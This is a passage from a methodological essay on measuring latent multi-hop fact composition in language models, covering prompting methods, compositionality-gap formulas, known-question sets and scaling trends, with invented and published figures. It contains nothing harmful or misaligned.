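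The model's CoT composability is 53 out of 60, or 88%. Of its 36 latent failures, 30 disappear when it writes out the steps, so those 30 are specific to latent answering. They account for 50 percentage points of the 60% gap. The other six account for the remaining 10 points and need a different explanation.

The written reasoning often shows what went wrong in those six cases. If the model writes that Lennon married Cynthia Powell and answers with her name, the question has two correct answers. If it answers "Ono Yoko" and gets no credit, the grader has marked a correct answer wrong. If it writes that Paul McCartney performed "Imagine" after naming Lennon in the knowledge check, it doesn't know that fact reliably.

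*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses this comparison to check its dataset. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and its misses looked like the model's own mistakes rather than flaws in the questions. Results have varied more in studies that teach models facts by fine-tuning. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts did well with written reasoning but stayed at chance without it. In the study by Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B missed most of the two-hop questions even with written reasoning, so most of its failures were not specific to answering without it.

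A failure that disappears when a model reasons in writing may still have more than one cause. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall single facts. If a model barely passed the knowledge check on Lennon's spouse, written reasoning may help it recall her name as well as connect her to the song.

### Getting a model to answer at once

The comparison only works if the latent condition really is latent, and simply asking for an immediate answer doesn't guarantee this. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and maths problems without answer options. They switched off each model's thinking mode or, for one model, set it to the minimum. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether the text around the answer contained a step of inference, and agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time. The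 table gives the share of replies that contained such a step:

| | Thinking off | Thinking off, and told to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Maths without options | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On the maths problems, the stricter instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Two-hop questions about facts have short answers and need less working, so models probably follow the instruction more often. But a researcher who only switches off the thinking mode can't assume that the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

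The form of the question also affects whether a model writes out its reasoning. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on them. With thinking off, it gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it had to judge a proposed answer, 10.5% of the time when it had to choose among options, and never when it had to produce the answer itself. Asking "Is Yoko Ono the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" could therefore produce more latent answers, but a guess would be right about half the time, and the model could work from Ono as well as from the song.

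Fill-in-the-blank prompts make it harder for a model to write out reasoning before it answers. Biran and colleagues had models continue "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the natural next word is a name. With a chat model, researchers can get a similar effect by prefilling the reply, which means writing its first words themselves. Lei and colleagues prefilled "The answer is" and an open answer box for four of their models. Some replies still had reasoning inside the box, and others gave an answer and then revised it, so the team scored the first boxed answer. Average accuracy on the maths problems was 33%, compared with 84% when thinking was off and the model could begin its reply freely.

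Much of that drop presumably comes from losing the written steps, but prefilling seems to lower accuracy in other ways too. On the yes/no questions, the strict instruction removed nearly all visible reasoning and barely lowered accuracy, yet accuracy with prefilling was 9 points lower than with that instruction. In a two-hop test, this kind of loss would look like a failure to compose. Using the same prefill in the knowledge check helps, because questions that the format disrupts are then more likely to be excluded.

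Many researchers combine several methods to keep models from writing out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) disabled the models' reasoning setting, included examples with immediate answers, and prefilled the response with "Answer:".

A token limit is another safeguard, but a weak one on its own. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* limited Gemini models to 20 tokens, which is easily enough for "John Lennon, so Yoko Ono". Researchers therefore also need a rule about what the reply can contain. Such a rule is simpler for two-hop questions than for maths, because researchers know the name of the intermediate step and can search for it, though a search for "John Lennon" would miss "the former Beatle". The rule should also reject lists of candidates, because a grader that looks for the right name anywhere in the reply would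 accept "Cynthia Powell or Yoko Ono", which gives the model two guesses.

The evaluator must still decide how to score the rejected replies. Suppose a model names the bridge entity in 20 of 100 replies and gives correct latent answers in 40 of the other 80. Counting the 20 as wrong gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 50%. If the model tends to write the bridge entity when a question is hard, the remaining 80 are easier than average and 50% is too high. Without further tests, we know only that its latent accuracy on all 100 questions is between 40% and 60%.

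### Models whose reasoning cannot be switched off

Some recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, reason before every reply, and their developers offer no way to turn this off. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a workaround that uses 20 example questions and a prefilled reply. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and any reply that came back with reasoning counted as wrong.

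The weakness is that the model might sometimes reason without OpenRouter returning the text. The post puts the probability that this greatly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%. Two observations support that low estimate. Gemini stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made much easier. A much higher token limit also made little difference to its scores, although it should have helped if there was hidden reasoning.

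The workaround can also change which replies get scored. One question asked the model to add two facts and name the element with that atomic number. Gemini always reasoned on this question at temperature 0, so the reported test used a temperature of 0.3 and repeated the request until a reply came back without reasoning. All eight replies collected this way were correct, but Gemini may have been more likely to skip its reasoning on attempts where the answer came easily.

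### The difference and the ratio

Yang and colleagues tested both conditions on SOCRATES, the dataset they built to avoid shortcuts. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly answered 92.8% of the questions whose facts it knew when it could write a chain of thought, and 7.6% when it couldn't. Since the model got nearly all of these questions right in writing, ambiguous questions, grading errors and unstable knowledge can't account for many of its failures without a chain of thought. The failure rate may differ for other types of question, because most questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge entity.

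The difference between the scores is 85.2 percentage points. The ratio of the latent score to the CoT score is

7.6 / 92.8 = 8.2%.

The difference estimates the share of questions that GPT-4o gets right only if it writes out its reasoning. The ratio estimates the share of questions it gets right with written reasoning that it also gets right without it. Both interpretations assume that the model never gets a question right without a chain of thought but wrong with one. If it sometimes does, the difference is the share it gets right only with a chain of thought minus the share it gets right only without one.

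Yang and colleagues found almost no cases of latent success and CoT failure, so both interpretations are safe here. But we can infer little from this about how GPT-4o reached its latent answers. With a CoT score of 92.8%, such cases would make up only about 0.5% of the questions (0.076 × 0.072) even if success in the two conditions were independent.

The difference and the ratio can both mislead when the CoT score is low. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on two-hop questions filtered to match what the original model knew. A version trained to write out its reasoning got 43.1% right, and a version trained to answer directly got 31.9%. The difference is only 11 points and the ratio is 74%, which makes latent answering look nearly as good as written reasoning, but the direct version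 got 68% of the questions wrong. The version that wrote out its reasoning got 57% wrong, although the original model supposedly knew the facts, so something other than latent composition was probably going wrong too.

We also can't tell from these two averages how many of the failures were specific to latent answering. The share of questions that needed written reasoning could be anywhere from 11%, if the other version also got right every question the direct version did, to 43%, if the two versions succeeded on entirely different questions. Narrowing this down would require cross-tabulating the answers, as in the invented table. Even then, the comparison would be between two separately trained models rather than two ways of using the same one.

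A low CoT score inflates the ratio. If GPT-4o had scored only 20% with CoT, its latent score of 7.6% would have given a ratio of 38% instead of 8.2%, even with the same latent ability. The difference would have shrunk from 85.2 points to 12.4. A study should therefore report both scores along with any measure that combines them.

Guessing also distorts both measures. Suppose a model actually composes the answers to 90% of questions in writing and 10% silently, and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest. Its measured scores are 92.5% and 32.5%. The difference falls from 80 points to 60, and the ratio rises from 11% to 35%. Dividing the difference by 1 − b, where b is the chance of a correct guess, restores the 80 points. To correct the ratio, one has to correct each score for chance before dividing.

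### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Researchers sometimes compare the two conditions with two models, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this on four tasks with 100 examples each. The tasks were to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, to add 100 to a number and double the result, to name the capital of a park's country, and to give the birth year of a book's author. The reasoning models could reason for up to 2,000 tokens. For OpenAI's models, the compositionality gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% for V3 and 31% for the reasoning model R1.

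R1 and o4-mini weren't answering latently, so these drops don't show that reasoning models are better at latent composition. Either model could write the name of a book's author in its reasoning and then look up one more fact. We would expect a smaller gap even if the reasoning models were just as bad as the others at composing in a single pass. Testing latent composition would require stopping them from reasoning, which for a model like o4-mini raises the same problems as for Gemini 3 Pro. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, and Khandelwal and Pavlick note that it's hard to say what caused the improvement in a proprietary model.

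More surprisingly, a gap of 18% or 31% remained when the models could write out the steps. Chain of thought also left some failures in Yu and colleagues' study of historical events, though it cut them three- to fivefold. The remaining gap in Khandelwal and Pavlick's results may be partly because a model has to infer the relations from the examples in their prompts. A list of books and years, for example, could at first suggest publication dates.

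The grading may also have contributed. A model could pass the knowledge check by giving "authentic" as the opposite of "bogus" and "auténtico" as the Spanish for "authentic". If it then used "genuine" as the opposite in the two-step task and answered "genuino", exact-match grading would count the answer as a failure to compose.

When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with reasoning than before. This suggests that unclear tasks had been holding back R1. They left the OpenAI models out of this test because those models' outputs were harder to constrain, so we don't know how much of o4-mini's 18% gap would have remained with the instructions.

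The ratio is misleading here too. V3's success rate of 59% is 86% of R1's 69%, while GPT-4o's 51% is only 62% of o4-mini's 82%. V3 looks much closer to its ceiling than GPT-4o does, mainly because R1's success rate is lower than o4-mini's.

### Putting the facts in the prompt

Written reasoning lets a model take the steps one at a time, but the model still has to recall both facts. In the other comparison, the prompt supplies the facts, and the model has to combine them without writing anything first. If it succeeds, its failures when answering from memory can't come from a general inability to take two steps in one pass.

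In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (October 2026) made this comparison with three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, using 30 relations with a single value, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. They kept 200 chains of each length. For the memory condition, they used a chain only if the model had correctly answered a separate question about each fact in it.

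In the prompt condition, the researchers replaced every name with an invented one, so the model couldn't use facts it had learned in training. They also mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model had to start from the right entity and follow the links. Without the decoys, a model asked for a birth year could pick the only year in the prompt.

The three models' scores were as follows:

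| | From memory | From the prompt, invented names | From the prompt, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 37–64% | 100% | not stated |
| Four hops | 12% or less | 81% for Kimi | not stated |
| Six hops | 2–6% | 4–29% | 36–71% |

At two hops, the compositionality gap is 36–63% when models recall the facts from memory and zero when the prompt supplies them. Because the models scored 100% with the prompt's facts, it hardly matters whether we compare the two conditions by difference or by ratio. The difference equals the ordinary gap, and the ratio equals the ordinary conditional accuracy.

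When models answer from memory, accuracy falls faster on longer chains than the two-hop scores suggest. A two-hop chain has one link between facts and a four-hop chain has three. If the best model succeeded at each link 64% of the time, independently, it would answer 0.64³, or 26%, of four-hop chains. No model answered more than 12%. Accuracy also falls on longer chains when the facts are in the prompt. Kimi's score fell from 99% at three hops to 58% at five, and DeepSeek's was at chance at five.

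The memory scores may be somewhat too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighboring entities, or in which a later entity appears in an earlier one's name. They didn't search training text for documents that mention both ends of a chain, as Yang and colleagues did for SOCRATES. One of Detkov and colleagues' example questions asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and many pages must mention both the film and the year. Some correct answers from memory could therefore come from shortcuts, in which case the true advantage of having the facts in the prompt is larger than measured.

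This result supports Balesni and colleagues' doubts about relying on the gap when the facts for a harmful plan are already in the prompt. For short chains, these models easily combined facts from the prompt without writing out their reasoning, so a large gap on facts recalled from memory would offer little reassurance in that situation.

### What else the prompt makes easier

The difference between 37–64% and 100% may not come entirely from recall, because stating the facts in the prompt also changes the task in several other ways.

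One difference is that the model can match text when the facts are in the prompt. If the prompt gives an invented performer for a song and later gives that performer's spouse, the performer's name appears in both sentences, so the model can find the second sentence by looking for the name. To answer from memory, it has to get from the song to some internal representation of Lennon, then use that to retrieve a fact stored under his name. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* makes the same point about a test in which the prompt included lookup tables for every hop. Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, but the post describes this as a simple algorithm that needs no knowledge.

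The order of the model's layers probably also matters less when the facts are in the prompt. A model recalling facts from memory may identify Lennon in too late a layer to look up his spouse, but facts in the prompt aren't tied to particular layers in this way. If the facts come before the question, the model may even do part of the composition before it reaches the question, because it can draw on earlier sentences as it reads later ones.

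The prompt also narrows the choice of answers. If it contains 17 chains that all end differently, a model that picks an ending at random would be right about 6% of the time. When a model answers from memory, the answer could be almost any person, place or year. Guessing can't explain a score of 100%, but it could explain Nemotron's and DeepSeek's results on the longest chains.

The two conditions also differ in the names they use. The third condition in *ImplicitHop* keeps the real names in the prompt, with real decoy chains, and it produced by far the best results at six hops. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models using both the prompt and their memory. That may be right, since a model that fails to find the next fact in the prompt could recall it instead. But real names may also be easier to tell apart than invented ones, even when the model remembers nothing useful about them.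 Giving the real names false relationships would help separate these explanations, because memory would not help the model answer.

Models can fail even two-hop questions when the facts are in the prompt. In another part of the study, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the models had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly named a direct neighbor 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The researchers aimed for an average of three connections per point, so about eight points would typically be two steps away, and a random guess would be right roughly 14% of the time, which is no worse than the weakest result. The researchers also tested 12 other models, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, and found the same pattern.

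This task is harder than following a chain because each point has several neighbors instead of one labelled link, and the model also has to rule out points only one step away. The perfect score on two-hop chains therefore depends on how easy those chains are to follow, and presenting the facts differently could give a much lower ceiling.

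## How the choice of formula changes the trend with model size

The measures described so far can give different results for whether the ability to compose facts improves or worsens with model size, even when they are calculated from the same answers. This is because larger models usually also know more facts, and each measure accounts for the extra knowledge differently.

### One set of answers, six results

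Suppose a small and a large model take the same 1,000 two-hop questions (the numbers are invented). The small model knows both facts for 200 questions. It gives the correct latent answer to 40 of these and the correct chain-of-thought answer to 140. The large model knows both facts for 800 questions, and gives the correct latent answer to 240 of these and the correct chain-of-thought answer to 760. Each model also guesses the correct latent answer to 2% of the questions for which it lacks a fact, which is 16 questions for the small model and 4 for the large one.

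| Measure | Small model | Large model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 5.6% | 24.4% | How many of all the questions the model gets right |
| Conditional two-hop accuracy | 20% | 30% | How often it gets the answer when it knows both facts |
| Chance-corrected conditional accuracy | 18.4% | 28.6% | The same, with an allowance for lucky guesses |
| Failures with both facts known, as a share of all questions | 16% | 56% | How much of the whole test it fails despite knowing the facts |
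| CoT composability minus conditional accuracy | 50 points | 65 points | How much it gains by writing out its reasoning |
| Conditional accuracy divided by CoT composability | 28.6% | 31.6% | How its latent success rate compares with its success rate in writing |

Raw, conditional and chance-corrected accuracy all rise with model size, and the ratio rises slightly. But failures as a share of all questions more than triple, and the gain from written reasoning also grows. Someone who defined the compositionality gap as either of the last two measures would report that composition gets worse as models grow.

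Much of the increase in raw accuracy comes from knowledge. If the large model still composed only 20% of its 800 known questions, its raw accuracy would be 16.4%. By this calculation, extra knowledge accounts for 10.8 of the 18.8 points gained, and better composition accounts for the other 8. But if we instead start with the small model's 200 known questions and raise its success rate from 20% to 30%, better composition adds only 2 points, which leaves 16.8 for knowledge. There is no unique way to split the gain, because raw accuracy depends on the product of the two factors and the split changes with which one we vary first.

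Conditional accuracy avoids this problem, but the same change can still sound large or small depending on whether it is reported as a success rate or as a compositionality gap. The large model's success rate is 1.5 times the small model's (30% against 20%), but its gap is only one-eighth smaller (70% against 80%).

The correction for chance lowers each score by less than two percentage points because b is only 2%. If b were 20%, the same conditional accuracies would be corrected to 0% and 12.5%, and the small model would appear unable to compose.

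Failures as a share of all questions also depend on k, the share of questions with both facts known, so the small model has few of them mainly because it rarely knows both facts. The large model would have to compose the facts correctly in 80% of the questions where it knows both to match the small model's 16%. This measure is still useful for deciding what to improve. Of the small model's 944 wrong answers, 784 involve a missing fact and only 160 (17%) are failures despite knowing both. The large model has 560 such failures among its 756 wrong answers (74%), so better composition would raise its score far more than the small model's.

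The gain from written reasoning grows because CoT composability rises by 25 points while latent accuracy rises by 10. The gain fairly describes how much each model benefits from writing, but its growth doesn't mean that the large model is worse at latent composition. The small model fails 30% of its known questions even with written reasoning, so its gain couldn't exceed 70 points even if it never gave a correct latent answer. The ratio partly corrects for this limit, but its 3-point rise is well within sampling error when the small model knows only 200 questions.

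### Gaps that grow with knowledge

Some studies subtract one accuracy from another without looking at individual questions. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of questions whose two steps a model solves separately, minus its accuracy on the combined questions. For the invented models, this gives 20 − 5.6 = 14.4 points and 80 − 24.4 = 55.6 points. These are slightly below the failure shares of 16% and 56%, only because each lucky answer to a question with a missing fact cancels out one failure.

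Each question in their benchmark combines a commonsense choice with one arithmetic operation. An example from the development set asks how many of the tools in a garage belong in a cabinet for electrical items, so the model has to pick out the electrical tools and then add up their numbers. The models wrote out their reasoning, so their scores on the 180 test questions say nothing about latent composition, but they do show how the choice of formula matters with real data:

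| Model | Both steps correct | Combined question correct | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art 3B | 57.8% | 33.9% | 23.9 points | 59% |
| DeepSeekR1 32B | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 points | 67% |
| SimpleRL 8B | 56.7% | 25.0% | 31.7 points | 44% |
| QVQ 72B | 87.8% | 56.7% | 31.1 points | 65% |

Between Art and DeepSeekR1, the difference grows, which suggests that the larger model is worse at combining steps, while the ratio improves. With 180 questions, either change could be noise. The comparison between SimpleRL and QVQ is clearer. Their differences are almost identical, at 57 and 56 questions, but SimpleRL's correct answers amount to less than half of the questions whose steps it can solve, and QVQ's to almost two thirds. (The ratio only approximates conditional accuracy, because a model may have solved some combined questions after failing one of the steps.)

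Alazraki and colleagues also tested non-experts, who got both steps right on 78.9% of the questions and the combined question right on 82.8%, a gap of −3.9 points. Counting failures question by question could never give a negative gap, but that count wasn't possible for individuals because nobody received both a combined question and its separate steps.

The formula in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, which subtracts the product of the two single-problem accuracies from the combined accuracy, has the same tendency. Combined accuracy can't be lower than zero, so the gap can't be larger than the product, and a model that is weak on the separate problems can only have a small gap. The study still found gaps 2 to 12 times as large in the cheaper models of four families as in the more expensive ones. The cheaper models did about as well on the separate problems, or slightly worse, so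 the formula can't have produced this result by itself. These were 2024 models writing out solutions to school maths problems, but the result illustrates why it is useful to compare models with nearly the same k. Raw accuracy, conditional accuracy and the failure share will then usually rank them in the same order.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports composition failures in maths as a share of all problems. It counts a failure when a model solves every tested intermediate step on its own but can't solve the full problem, even with an outline of the steps and their answers. This was the largest of five failure categories for every model, accounting for 33–48% of the problems. Converting this share into a conditional failure rate also requires knowing how often the model solved all the steps. A share of 33% would mean a failure rate of 55% if the model solved all the steps for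 60% of the problems, but 37% if it solved them for 90%.

### Own-known and common-known sets

Conditional accuracy is also hard to compare across models, because researchers usually calculate it on each model's own-known set, the questions whose facts that model knows. The large model's set contains 800 questions and the small model's contains 200. The extra 600 may well be harder, because they involve facts that the small model never learned, which are probably more obscure and appear in fewer contexts in the training text.

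Suppose the large model knows the facts for all 200 of the small model's questions and composes 70 of them:

| Questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 whose facts both models know | 40 (20%) | 70 (35%) |
| 600 whose facts only the large model knows | not scored | 170 (28%) |
| Own-known set | 40 of 200 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

The large model is 15 points better on the same 200 questions, but only 10 points better when each model is scored on its own-known set. If the extra questions were harder, the trend could reverse. For example, if the large model composed only 60 of the other 600, it would score 130 out of 800 on its own-known set, or 16%, below the small model's 20%. The own-known sets would instead exaggerate the improvement if the newly learned facts belonged to a type that models combine easily.

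In their study of shortcuts, Yang and colleagues deal with this by comparing models on a common-known set, the questions whose facts all the compared models know. In the invented example, this set is the 200 questions in the top row, on which the models score 20% and 35%. Both models answer the same questions, so neither gets an easier set.

However, the weakest model limits the shared set of questions. The comparison loses the 600 questions for which only the large model gets both facts right, although they are the best evidence of how well it combines obscure facts. Adding a still weaker model that gets both facts right for just 20 questions would leave at most 20 in the set. The set also shrinks as more models are added, even if none is that weak. Ten models that each got both facts right for 80% of the questions would share only 11% of them if their results were independent (0.8¹⁰). Real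 models tend to get the same famous facts right, so they would share more than that, but mostly questions about famous facts.

A smaller set of questions also makes it harder to distinguish the models. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, the set common to all models was small because OpenAI's o1 was tested on only 70 questions, not because of what the models knew. Other models were tested on 350 or 1,050. When the researchers compared each pair of models on all the questions that both had been given, 35 of the 55 pairs differed significantly. On the 70 common questions, only 15 pairs did.

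In a study of two-hop questions, comparing each pair of models on the questions they share would also keep more of the data. Two large models could then be compared on hundreds of questions that a small model would have ruled out. But each comparison would use different questions, so the results might not form one ranking. Model A could beat B on one set, B could beat C on another, and C could beat A on a third. There are also many pairs to test, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that testing them all without correction can give unstable rankings. It instead fits a single statistical model to all the scores. This method is for models that answer the same questions, so it suits a common-known set better than a collection of own-known sets.

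A common-known set also doesn't correct errors in the knowledge check. If the small model passes the check by luck, the question stays in the set and still makes the effect of size on composition look larger than it is.

Yang and colleagues drop a guessable question only when the model gets the full question right, so two models that answer the same single-fact questions correctly can still end up with different question sets. A researcher could keep the set the same for all models by dropping any question that at least one of them can solve from an ablated prompt, but this would shrink the set further.

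The common-known set is better for measuring a trend with size, because it shows whether larger models do better on the same questions. The own-known set is better for describing a single model, for example when an overseer wants to know how much of its knowledge the model can combine silently. A study can report both, along with the larger models' accuracy on the questions excluded because the smallest model didn't know a required fact. If larger models do much better on the common set but poorly on the excluded questions, their improvement is probably limited to well-known facts.

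### When every type improves but the total falls

Own-known sets can also differ in their mix of question types. Suppose a small and a large model answer two types of question, one with a country as the bridge entity and one with a year. Their results on the questions whose facts they know are as follows (again, the numbers are invented):

| Bridge entity | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
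| Country | 72 of 180 (40%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year | 1 of 20 (5%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Total | 73 of 200 (36.5%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |

The large model does better on both types, but its total is 14.5 points lower. Countries make up 90% of the small model's known questions and only 30% of the large model's, because the large model has learned many more facts about years. A chart of the totals would show the compositionality gap growing from 63.5% to 78%.

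This is an example of Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) explains that the reversal seems paradoxical only if one overlooks the difference between averaged and aggregated performance. The paradox also affects trends, and in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) developed a method that searches for it by comparing the trend in a whole dataset with the trends in its subgroups. Applied to answers on the website Stack Exchange, the method confirmed one known case and found several new ones.

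One remedy is to apply the same mix to both models. With the small model's mix of 90% countries, the small model scores 36.5% and the large model 46%. With the large model's mix of 30% countries, the scores are 15.5% and 22%, and with equal weights they are 22.5% and 30%. The large model scores higher each time, by 6.5 to 9.5 points. But if it did better on one type and worse on the other, the choice of mix could determine which model scored higher, and a full account would require the separate results for each type.

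Reweighting also has a drawback, because giving the two types equal weight would make the small model's total depend heavily on one answer. The small model got one of the 20 year questions right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 24%. The large model's 10% falls well inside this range, so with real data we couldn't tell whether it had improved on year questions.

The 22% total still correctly describes the large model's own-known set, since the model has a 22% chance of answering a question drawn at random from that set. But the drop from 36.5% to 22% does not mean the large model has lost some ability to compose, because it answers three times as many questions correctly and has a higher success rate on each type.

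### Country and year questions in SOCRATES

The difference between the invented types is small compared with the one Yang and colleagues found on SOCRATES. Their best models composed more than 80% of the questions with a country as the bridge entity, but only about 6% of those with a year. One type of year question makes up 4,484 of the 7,232 cases (62%), while all the country questions together make up 166.

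Suppose a model knew the facts for every country and year question and composed 80% of the first kind and 6% of the second. Its score on the two together would be

(0.80 × 166 + 0.06 × 6,975) / 7,141 ≈ 7.7%.

If each type had equal weight, the score would be 43%. Neither figure is a natural summary of the model's ability, because the first depends on which questions passed the filters and the second on an arbitrary decision to count a country question as much as 42 year questions. Doubling accuracy on country questions from 40% to 80% would also add less than one point to the total.

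The total can also change with knowledge alone. Imagine a smaller model that composes exactly as well, at 80% and 6%, but knows the facts for only 120 of the country questions and 1,000 of the year questions. Its total would be

(0.80 × 120 + 0.06 × 1,000) / 1,120 ≈ 13.9%.

The smaller model would score almost twice as high as the larger one without being any better at composing. Whether this happens with real models depends on which facts they know, but it's plausible that a small model is more likely to know an obscure person's country than their birth year.

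Other studies also find large differences between types. In their first study, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of latent reasoning inside Llama 2 models, using 52 types of two-hop question. Both steps appeared to work together in about 40% of cases on average, compared with 25% by chance. But for up to 23% of the types, they did so in more than 80% of cases. An average over all types would change a great deal if a model's known questions shifted towards or away from that group.

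It's hard to predict which way such a shift would move the total. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests of Llama 3 3B on 18 tasks, there was no correlation (r² = 0.00) between how often the model could solve both hops of a task and how often it could also solve their combination. The questions a larger model adds to its known set could therefore come from tasks it composes well or badly. When Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models of different sizes, they pooled four tasks and used each model's own-known set, so a changing mix of tasks could explain some of the decline they report in the gap.

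The mix of questions affects scores even when models know almost all the facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* compared Gemini 3 Pro with Claude Opus 4 on two sets of two-hop questions. In both tests, the prompt included filler tokens (fixed text without useful content, here counting to 300) between the question and the answer. On the full set, Gemini answered 60% correctly and Opus 31%. On a narrower set of facts that the post's author expected to be more prominent in models' memory, Gemini scored 53% and Opus 52%.

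The full set includes many questions about the winners of Oscars, Nobel Prizes and the Miss America contest. The narrower set has only questions about which US state was the nth to join the Union or which element has a given atomic number. Gemini composes facts about twice as often as Opus on the full set, but there is no real difference between them on the narrower one. The post suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini is much better at recalling facts about award winners. Narrowing the set also changed the examples in the prompt, which may have affected Gemini's score.

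### Figures to publish

The most useful thing a study can publish is each model's result on every question, with a label for each fact that the question uses. Readers can then build any common-known set, compare two models on the same questions, and allow for questions that share a fact. To keep the questions out of future training data, researchers can number them and leave out the text. If a study can't publish individual results, readers can still calculate all the measures in this section from the following figures, given separately for each model and question type:

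- the number of questions asked, and the number for which the model knew the first fact, the second fact and both
- the number of correct latent answers, counted separately for questions with both facts known and for the rest
- among the questions with both facts known, the number the model answered correctly both with and without CoT, only with it, only without it, and neither way
- the guessing baseline b and how the researchers chose it
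- the number of questions excluded as guessable or because the reply named the bridge entity, and how many of these the model answered correctly
- the same counts for the common-known set, with a list of the models that define it

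## What studies report for larger and newer models

Few studies publish all of these counts, so readers often have to work out from the available figures whether another formula would change a study's trend. The choice of models also matters. Models in one family, such as Llama 3 with 1 billion and with 405 billion parameters, differ mainly in size. Models released years apart also differ in their training data, design and training methods, and developers often keep these details secret. If a newer model composes facts better than an older one, the number of parameters may therefore not be the reason.

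### GPT-3 and Llama 2

The earliest result came from Press and colleagues, who tested the GPT-3 family and found that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew. As Yang and colleagues report in their first study, accuracy on single-hop questions rose faster with size than accuracy on multi-hop questions. In October 2026, Venuto and Venuto still cited this finding as evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem.

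The two growth rates alone can't establish this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 50% of single-hop questions correctly and a large one 80%. If successes on the two hops are independent, the models know both facts for 25% and 64% of the two-hop questions. If each model composes 60% of those, raw two-hop accuracy rises from 15% to 38%, and the gap stays at 40%. But if the large model composes 70%, its raw accuracy is 45%. Single-hop accuracy has still risen slightly faster, by 30 points against 29.8, yet the gap has fallen to 30%. Telling these cases apart requires each model's accuracy on the questions whose facts it knows. Yang and colleagues describe the GPT-3 result as a ratio based on how often models solve all the sub-problems but miss the full question. If that ratio were flat, the gap as a share of all questions would have grown, from 10% to 26% in the case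 where both models compose 60%.

Shortcuts are less likely to explain the flat gap than one might expect. For most of the questions that Press and colleagues used, the head and answer entities appear together in some document. Larger models generally memorize more, so direct links between the two entities should have helped them most and made the gap appear to shrink.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they replaced "Superstition" with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the original song made Wonder's name more prominent in the model's hidden state. They measured this with the logit lens at the last word of the phrase that describes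 him. In a second version, they kept the song but changed the relation, for instance to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

For the second hop, they shifted the model's internal state in the direction that made Wonder's name more prominent. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts for which each test succeeded, at the layer where it succeeded most often:

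| | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Signs of the first hop grew with size, mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but signs of the second hop did not. With the song changed, the number of question types on which the first-hop test succeeded more than 80% of the time rose from 18 to 34 out of 52. For the second hop, that number fell from 10 to 5. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference could be why the gap in GPT-3 didn't shrink, since larger models get better at working out who "the singer of 'Superstition'" is but not at using that to find the answer.

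These percentages aren't compositionality gaps and can't be converted into them, because the tests don't check whether the model answers correctly or knows the facts. This matters most for the first hop. A model that doesn't know who sang "Superstition" is unlikely to recall Wonder, so part of the growth may come from the larger model's better knowledge of singers. Restricting the test to songs whose singer all three models can name would remove this effect and might leave a flatter trend. The second-hop test is less affected because it compares the model with its own answer about Wonder's mother, whether or not that answer is right.

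Yang and colleagues found that the share of prompts passing both tests rose with model size, from 38% to 43% (against 25% by chance), when the first test changed the relation, but did not rise when it changed the song. They intervened on only one layer at a time, so these figures may understate what a large model can do if it spreads the second step over several layers.

### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

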